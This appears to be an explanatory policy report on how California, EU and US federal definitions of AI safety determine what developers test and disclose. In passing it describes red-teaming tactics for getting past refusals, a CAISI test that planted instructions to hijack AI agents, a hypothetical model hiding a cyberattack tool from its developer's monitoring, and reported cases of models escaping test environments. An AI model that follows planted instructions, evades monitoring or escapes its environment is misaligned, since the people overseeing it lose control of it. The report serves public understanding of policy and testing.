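# How legal and procurement definitions of AI safety shape what gets tested

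## How a legal definition leads to a test

Legislators who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI), presidents who issue executive orders on it and agencies that buy AI software all have to define the systems and dangers they mean. Engineers have reason to read these definitions as closely as lawyers do, because a company that builds AI models can learn from them much of what it must test, document and report.

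California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 (SB 53), reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), concerns "catastrophic" risks. These are, broadly, single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A chatbot that gives one patient lethal medical advice falls outside that definition. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is much broader and covers some of what California's law leaves out, though its limits are different. Companies had begun testing for several of these dangers before any statute required it, so a test that matches a legal definition was not necessarily created because of it.

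### Tests and the papers that come out of them

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes evaluations of a model's output alone from evaluations of what people can do with the model's help. In a benchmark, which covers only output, testers give the model a fixed set of questions and grade its answers. An uplift study compares people who attempt a task using the model with people who attempt it without. In a RAND study from January 2024 that CSET cites, participants planned a hypothetical biological attack, and their expertise affected their plans more than access to a language model did.

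Red-teaming is testing in which people or other models try to defeat a model's safeguards or make it behave harmfully. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, a red-teamer might pose as a vaccine researcher, or break the request into a dozen routine questions about incubators, and note which approach gets an answer. People use the term loosely. RAND, for example, called its uplift study a red-team study.

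All these tests measure danger indirectly. To estimate whether a model could assist a biological attack, testers count correct answers or hours of planning saved, and CSET warns against overstating what such figures show about real attacks. When a law defines danger by a death toll, such as 50 deaths, someone still has to decide which test score corresponds to it, and in practice the developer usually does.

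Developers record such decisions in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangers the company tests for, what results trigger safeguards, and who decides. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework in December 2025. Nine of them named capability levels that would require new precautions. In the version METR quoted, OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, where a model could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, the company must have safeguards in place even during development.

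The developer publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model and describes how it was tested. In the card for deep research, a product that searches the web and writes up its findings, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. A reader can compare that sentence with the definition of "High" to see how close the company thought its models were to meeting it.

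A developer files an incident report after something has gone wrong. In California, the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A hypothetical report might state that on 3 March an unreleased model hid a cyberattack tool from its developer's monitoring software, and explain why this made a catastrophe materially more likely. Real reports will be hard to find because California exempts them from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027.

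### What people mean by "AI safety"

The word "safety" has several meanings, so it gives a company little guidance on which of these tests to run. Some engineers use it to mean reliability, as when a self-driving car stops at red lights. Civil-rights lawyers are more likely to think of a hiring tool that rejects applicants because of their race. Others mean preventing mass harm, chiefly from weapons and large cyberattacks. Security specialists worry about attacks on the model itself, such as theft or the poisoning of its training data. In *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, an article on the news site Axios, specialists agreed on what security means but disagreed about how much safety includes.

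Two governments renamed their AI testing bodies in 2025 and changed which harms they emphasised. When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the stated goal was to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. On 3 June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tasked it with evaluating "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", along with possible backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems.

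The British change is easy to overstate. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been security from the start. The new remit also included fraud and child sexual abuse images, which go well beyond the ordinary meaning of "security". Ten days later, the government still accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The harms listed in a remit are a better guide to what an institute tests than the institute's name.

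### The four parts of a definition

A legal definition has to supply four things before anyone can design a test: who and which models the rule covers, which harms count, how large the harm must be, and what event triggers the duty. SB 53 supplies all four. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists the harms, sets the threshold at more than 50 people or $1 billion, and attaches duties to particular events, such as releasing a new model or discovering an incident.

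In an invented case, a company called Larkfield has revenue of $2 billion a year and has trained a general-purpose model, Wren, with 3 × 10^26 operations. The law requires any company with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to test, before release, whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. Larkfield would probably hire virologists and chemists to write hard questions for Wren, run an uplift study with science graduates, and pay red-teamers to try to get past Wren's refusals.

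If the drafters raised the computation threshold to 10^27 and changed nothing else, Larkfield would not have to do any testing, even though Wren would be just as capable as before. If they instead covered every model sold to laboratories, whatever its size, the rule would apply to small firms with specialised biology models. Some of those models produce protein sequences and cannot hold a conversation, so testers could not use exam questions and would need another method.

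If the definition included the computation figure again but covered unlawful discrimination against more than 50 people instead of weapons, Larkfield would no longer need virologists. It would send Wren pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age, and compare the scores.

Lowering the harm threshold in the weapons definition from more than 50 deaths to one would change the test. A weapon that kills many people takes sustained expert help over many steps, so a good test follows Wren through all of them. A single poisoning may take only one correct answer, so Larkfield would have to ask thousands of short questions about toxins that a person could make in a kitchen. Even one failure to refuse in a thousand attempts would start to matter.

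The last variation keeps the original harm and size but changes the event that triggers the duty. If the duty begins when Larkfield's own staff start to use Wren, the company must test months earlier, perhaps on a version that has not yet been trained to refuse anything. If it begins when Larkfield learns of an attack, the company doesn't have to test in advance, but it needs records of what Wren told people and someone who can work out whether those answers contributed to the attack.

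Drafters face a trade-off between narrow and broad definitions when they choose the harms and the event. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested after vetoing an earlier bill, advised starting incident reporting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly inclusive criteria elsewhere had buried useful reports among less useful ones. It also called for criteria broad enough to catch unforeseen dangers, so it recommended widening the list as reports come in. That works only if unforeseen kinds of incident first reach the regulator by some other route.

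### Duties to test and duties to disclose

Even a complete definition does not settle what a developer must do about it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act imposes a duty to test. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools", and must conduct and document adversarial testing (red-teaming). A provider that ran no evaluations would break the law even if it disclosed this.

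A pure duty to disclose is weaker. Larkfield could satisfy one by publishing the sentence "We did not test Wren for biological risks", provided it was true. SB 53 mostly imposes duties of this kind. Before or at release, a large frontier developer must publish summaries and results of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, in a system card if it chooses. It must also report how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law appears to allow the answer "not at all". Developers with revenue of $500 million or less whose models are equally large need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and supported languages.

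The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) read SB 53 as an attempt by its author, Senator Scott Wiener, to step back from the direct mandates of the bill that Newsom had vetoed. California Legislature committee staff (2025) noted that the July 2025 draft set no particular standards for companies' safety plans. Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

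SB 53 differs less from the European rules than it appears to, because both leave the developer a large say in what counts as a worrying result. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and then to follow that description, so a company that promises an uplift study has to run one. It also bars the developer from making materially false statements about its compliance. In Europe, a provider can show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice. The passage that METR quotes from the Code has companies define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. However, the European Commission can judge whether the testing was adequate, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

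A government contract works differently, by making a test a condition of the sale. An agency that wants Wren for translation can require Larkfield to prove that Wren is accurate in six dialects, a test unrelated to weapons or to any statute. Such a condition may demand far more than the law does, but a developer can avoid it by turning down the contract.

### Why laws count computation

Several of these laws decide which models they cover by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as many. A cluster of 10,000 processors, each running nonstop at 10^15 operations a second, would perform 10^25 operations in about twelve days and 10^26 in just under four months. The European Commission has estimated that a 10^25 training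 run costs tens of millions of euros. An analysis for the California Legislature described companies at the 10^26 level as spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the European threshold and well under the Californian one. The first model it placed above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26.

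Computation appeals to legal drafters because a company can estimate it before training starts. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and evidence of harm only after release, when it is too late to ask for precautions during training. Bommasani and colleagues add that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring computation. They are wary of using the number of employees as a measure, because small teams can build very influential models (they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek), while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

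Bommasani and colleagues are also wary of relying on computation alone. It doesn't show how widely people will use a model, and it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. Better algorithms also keep changing how much capability a given amount of computation produces. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model had used, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a computation threshold may work best as an easily applied first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

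The European rule is closer to that advice than the Californian one. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model above 10^25 is only presumed to have the capabilities that bring the extra duties. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, may argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the extra duties. California's definition has no procedure for exempting a model above its threshold or including one below it, so a dangerous model below 10^26 stays outside the law until the legislature amends it.

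A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about 4.6 times a year, which is tenfold every eighteen months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26 in April 2025; its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 and 81. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed American cutoff of 10^25, arguing that it would raise costs for smaller developers. The leading models were by then at roughly 10^27, a hundred times the cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

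*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the regimes it examined had an independent technical means of verifying the computation that developers report, so outsiders can only estimate it. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates the figure from the model's benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It listed 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 but could not confidently rule out as being above it. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and very few concluded that they were. California has told its Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders can verify the definitions when it recommends changes to them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

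## Safety in US executive orders and federal bills

The threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law appeared earlier in Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Since then the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary testing. The main exception came in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's most capable models.

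### The 2023 order and its reporting rule

An executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind a private company only where Congress has given the president some power over companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

The order's main term, in the text printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), was "dual-use foundation model". This meant a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that showed "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

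- making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation

The order's definition covered a model even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, such as training it to refuse.

The order defined "AI red-teaming" as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and mentioned discriminatory outputs among the flaws a red team might look for. The reporting rule was narrower. Companies developing a dual-use foundation model, or intending to, had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and red-team results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on the testing. Until it did,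 companies had to report any results they had on four subjects: biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Those four subjects don't quite match the three dangers. They left out chemical and nuclear weapons and didn't list deception separately, although testing for self-replication covers part of what people fear from a model that evades control. The interim rule also covered only tests a company had already run. If Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, had never tested Wren for biological risks, it would have had no results to send.

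The order also set a temporary threshold for the reporting rule, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold would have covered some specialised biology models that a single high threshold misses. Epoch AI estimates that no released model passed 10^26 operations while the order was in force, but the rule did apply to companies training or planning a model above that threshold.

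In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report safety test results to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey and in September 2024 proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. The rule was not yet final when the executive order was revoked, and NIST's guidance for developers of these models was still in draft. The government did not publish the companies' answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reporting requirement led to any extra testing.

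The testing that outsiders could see came from voluntary agreements by Anthropic and OpenAI to give NIST's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering biology, cyberattacks and software development. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out other frontier companies.

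### From safety to security

Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, three days after the revocation. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) makes "global AI dominance" the aim of policy and calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It does not identify any dangerous capabilities or request any tests. The order directs officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and write an action plan.

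The AI Action Plan of July 2025 restored some of the testing. It confirmed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, would test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks, including nuclear risks. It also called for CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions, and for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. A separate order on "woke AI" made avoiding ideological bias a condition of federal purchasing.

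The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from outside attack. That is broadly right, but the shift was incomplete, since both Biden and Trump included weapons among the dangers to address. Emphasis fell most on loss of control. Under Biden, companies had to report some test results on this danger, while Trump's Action Plan treated it as a subject for government-funded research.

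### What CAISI has tested

CAISI cannot force a company to submit a model, and most of the evaluations it has published concern Chinese models that anyone can download. The first, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reported that DeepSeek lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption". Of these, only security is a kind of safety in any usual sense, while the other three are measures of commercial competition.

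The security tests did find risks that users would want to know about. In one test, testers planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read during an ordinary task, then checked whether the agent abandoned the task to follow them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. When testers used a common technique to get around refusals, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

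Later evaluations followed a similar pattern. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. It also found that the model had a tenth as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. NIST's list of the centre's work also includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese firm Z.ai, and an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies are buying.

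In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested only the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the files needed to run it, by 27 July. Once the weights were public, anyone would be able to run a copy and remove its safeguards, and Moonshot would not be able to recall them. Testing before that date gave defenders a little warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the most recent cyber-capable frontier models.

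CAISI's publications repeatedly address the dangers of hacking, hijacked agents and censorship. Biological and chemical weapons are also in its remit but appear much less often, perhaps because detailed results could help an attacker.

By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, described an office with no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some critics feared that the White House might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre is now called the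 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The cyber order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The announcement alarmed officials in an administration that had tried to minimize regulation, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409.

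The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) creates the category "covered frontier model" but doesn't say what belongs in it. Instead, it directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects military networks, then decides which models exceed the threshold.

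A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the two sides can choose together. This is meant to let partners such as power companies or banks use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have a similar one. The process is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release.

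The new category would sort models very differently from Biden's. Suppose Wren is excellent at virology and mediocre at hacking. Its training computation was well over the 2023 threshold, but it would not be a covered frontier model under the 2026 order, however much it could help someone grow a pathogen. A much smaller model built only to break into networks could qualify under the 2026 order, even if its training computation was below the 2023 threshold.

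Trump's 2026 order improves on Biden's in one respect, because officials can use the model themselves and look for things the developer missed, rather than just receive the developer's own results. The Congressional Research Service warns that a 30-day review may still fail to identify some risks, and that there could be gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria for covered models are too narrow.

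Outsiders cannot easily judge the criteria because the White House has kept them private. It reviewed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Two days later, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds, which models were included or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

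Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a published cyber benchmark could show attackers what the NSA considers dangerous, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But companies that haven't seen the threshold cannot design their own tests around it, so the definition gives most developers no guidance beyond the word "cyber".

Three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the military and intelligence agencies. It directs them to ensure the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum binds the agencies and affects developers only through what the agencies ask of their suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum mentions agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their systems on classified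 military networks.

### The export letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the government disclaimed any licensing requirement for releases, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The letter treated access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as an export.

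The restriction formally applied to foreigners, but Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which is a notice to a particular company that its product needs a licence. According to the essay, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a model answers a question from someone abroad.

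Two weeks later Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*.

The letter had a more immediate effect on a developer than any earlier federal testing arrangement, but it gave other companies no general standard to test against. A developer with a similar model could guess that strong hacking ability had drawn the department's attention, without knowing what test result would prompt a similar letter or which safeguards would satisfy the secretary.

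### The White House Accord

By September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). An order issued the same day replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

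The accord covers more dangers than the June order. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that under the accord companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways". This last provision brings loss of control back into federal policy in a practical form. It sets no minimum harm, so it would cover a model that entered one small company's server in an unintended way.

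The accord puts three layers of checking above these internal controls: a separate internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, which is different from measuring what the model can do. For example, an auditor might confirm that Larkfield's monitoring software records every internet connection Wren makes, without ever examining whether Wren could design a toxin.

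The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, but his administration has not said how it will check that they do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The following week Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The White House has also asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks.

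### The order against state laws

The administration kept its own testing voluntary and also tried to limit what states could require. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It objects that state laws create 50 different regimes, push developers to embed "ideological bias" in models and sometimes regulate beyond state borders. Its example is a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which it says might force models to produce false results. The order treats the danger as states making models less truthful, while civil-rights lawyers would say the danger is the discrimination.

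The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It does not require developers to run any tests. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. The administration needs Congress to replace the state laws with a single national rule, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation. The topics it lists include children, creators, free speech and the workforce. The only recommendation on frontier models that the Congressional Research Service quotes is that Congress "establish plans to mitigate potential concerns" in consultation with industry.

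### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to go much further, though none of their proposals had become law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them: the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so a developer would still have to meet California's definitions.

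The proposals attach different consequences to evaluations. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so it does not specify what result a developer's model must achieve. Schiff's proposal would require approval before an advanced model's release, a kind of requirement deliberately left out of Executive Order 14409. It would give developers the strongest reason to test for whatever the regulator considers dangerous, since a poor result could keep a product off the market.

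The SAFE AI draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could presumably examine models during training and internal use, stages that a review just before release would miss. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability, like the accord's wording on hacking, would cover harms far below California's threshold. A developer facing such claims would want to test how its agents behave when they hit an obstacle, and to keep good logs. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

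Two other proposals reflect how much Congress disagrees about which dangers AI legislation should address. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation before deployment, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but it targets discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would cover transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models. A company could do well on every test under one proposal while doing almost nothing to meet the requirements of the other.

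Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill defines the danger as a type of system and does not require any particular harm. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Its supporters use "superintelligence" to mean something far beyond present systems, so the word now has a much narrower meaning in the bill than in the executive branch.

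Under a ban, the main test would be whether a model has a forbidden trait, and safeguards would be no defence if it did. Which models were banned would therefore depend largely on how the law described the precursors. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Any of these bills that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

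## Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has passed none of these bills, so the main binding American rules on frontier models come from three states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois's SB 315 follow on 1 January 2027. All three laws use the term "catastrophic risk" to set what a large frontier developer must cover in its safety framework and published assessments. The developer can leave any danger outside the definition, however serious, out of both.

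### The definition clause by clause

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk begins with a "foreseeable and material risk", so a catastrophic risk can exist before anyone is harmed. The statute doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no probability threshold. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, thinks there is a one in 20,000 chance that its model Wren will help someone kill 10,000 people this year, which is an average of half a death. Larkfield could call the risk immaterial because the attack is so unlikely, or material because it would be so bad, and the text doesn't clearly rule out either reading.

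The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Storage presumably matters because thieves could copy the model's weights from the company's servers. Use includes work by the company's own staff before release. The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a lower bar than being its only cause. The activity could meet that bar even if a terrorist needed a laboratory and two accomplices as well as the model.

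The harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. Serious injuries count as much as deaths, so an attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills no one meets the threshold. Property can be intangible, so stolen data or cryptocurrency could count.

All of the harm has to arise from "a single incident", another term that the statute leaves undefined. During that incident the model must be doing at least one of these things:

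- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user

The weapons clause covers a model that helps a person by following their instructions, but the cyberattack clause does not. If a criminal gang used Wren to plan an attack on a power grid and checked its work at every step, the attack could do $5 billion of damage and still fall outside the definition, because humans supervised the model throughout. If the gang gave Wren a target and left it unsupervised, the attack would probably fall inside. Many real attacks will fall between these two cases, and the statute does not specify how much supervision is "meaningful".

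SB 53 excludes several kinds of risk. One exclusion covers information that the public can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Larkfield could therefore defend Wren's answer by citing a textbook that contains the same information, but not by citing a rival's chatbot. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation that used Wren and killed 200 people would not count. Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded if the model did not materially contribute to it. Under a separate section, a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, is not property damage.

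The exclusion for public information follows advice from Bommasani and colleagues that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. *SB 53*, a September 2025 staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, illustrates the difference. A search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, while a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person through making a new one. An uplift study can measure this difference if its comparison group has access to the internet and textbooks.

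SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second, slightly wider definition of catastrophic risk, which covers any foundation model rather than only frontier models. The chapter could therefore protect an employee responsible for safety at Larkfield who reports a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though Larkfield's published plan need not mention that model.

### Four cases

Suppose a user with no training in biology asks Wren for help growing a pathogen, and Wren works out why each failed culture died. If the pathogen could foreseeably kill more than 50 people when released, the definition covers this case most clearly. The case would fall outside the definition if Wren had only repeated a published protocol, or if the pathogen could harm only a single household. A case is harder to classify when every fact Wren supplies is public but scattered across a hundred papers.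 The staff's comparison with search engines suggests legislators wanted such help to count, because no single source offers it in a similar form.

As evidence of this danger, the staff cite a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students used chatbots for an hour, got around their safeguards and identified four pathogens that might cause a pandemic. The chatbots also explained how to make the pathogens and named DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. The staff describe no comparison group that used ordinary web searches, so the exercise can't show how much the chatbots added.

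In the second case, Wren, acting alone, breaks into a logistics company and wipes its servers, causing $200 million in damage. This conduct is on the statute's list, but the damage is a fifth of the required amount, so the attack is not a catastrophe under the statute unless it also seriously injures more than 50 people, for instance by disabling a hospital. It may still be evidence of a catastrophic risk. A model that can do $200 million of damage to one company might do $2 billion to another, and Larkfield would struggle to argue afterwards that the larger attack was unforeseeable.

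Repeated attacks are harder to classify. If Wren attacked five companies in a month and caused $250 million in damage to each, the total would be $1.25 billion, but California would probably count five separate incidents, each too small to qualify. A single piece of malware that spread to all five in one night looks more like one incident. It is also unclear which losses count. Wiped data is lost property, but sales missed while systems were down may not be.

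A market crash caused by lawful AI trading would not count as a catastrophic risk. Suppose thousands of trading agents running on Wren sell at once and shares lose $300 billion in value. The exclusion for equity covers all of that loss. Even if investors lost another $10 billion on bonds, which the exclusion doesn't mention, lawful selling on a user's instructions is not a cyberattack, a listed crime or an escape from control. If Wren instead broke into an exchange and stole $2 billion in cash, that would count.

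Finally, suppose investigators link sixty deaths over two years to one chatbot that encouraged users in crisis to harm themselves. The number is high enough, but the deaths did not happen in one incident. A lawyer could argue that one flawed training run was the incident, but would still have to show that encouraging self-harm falls within the listed conduct, and nothing on the list plainly describes it. California regulates companion chatbots under other statutes, which do not impose SB 53's testing or reporting requirements for catastrophic risk.

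### How the definition narrowed

Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered more of these cases. It used the term "critical harm". *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June 2024 version, lists what the term included. In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which at first dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of 9 July 2025, announced that the bill would also require the largest AI companies to disclose their safety practices. Another committee analysis, *SB 53* (2025), records the bill's wording from that month.

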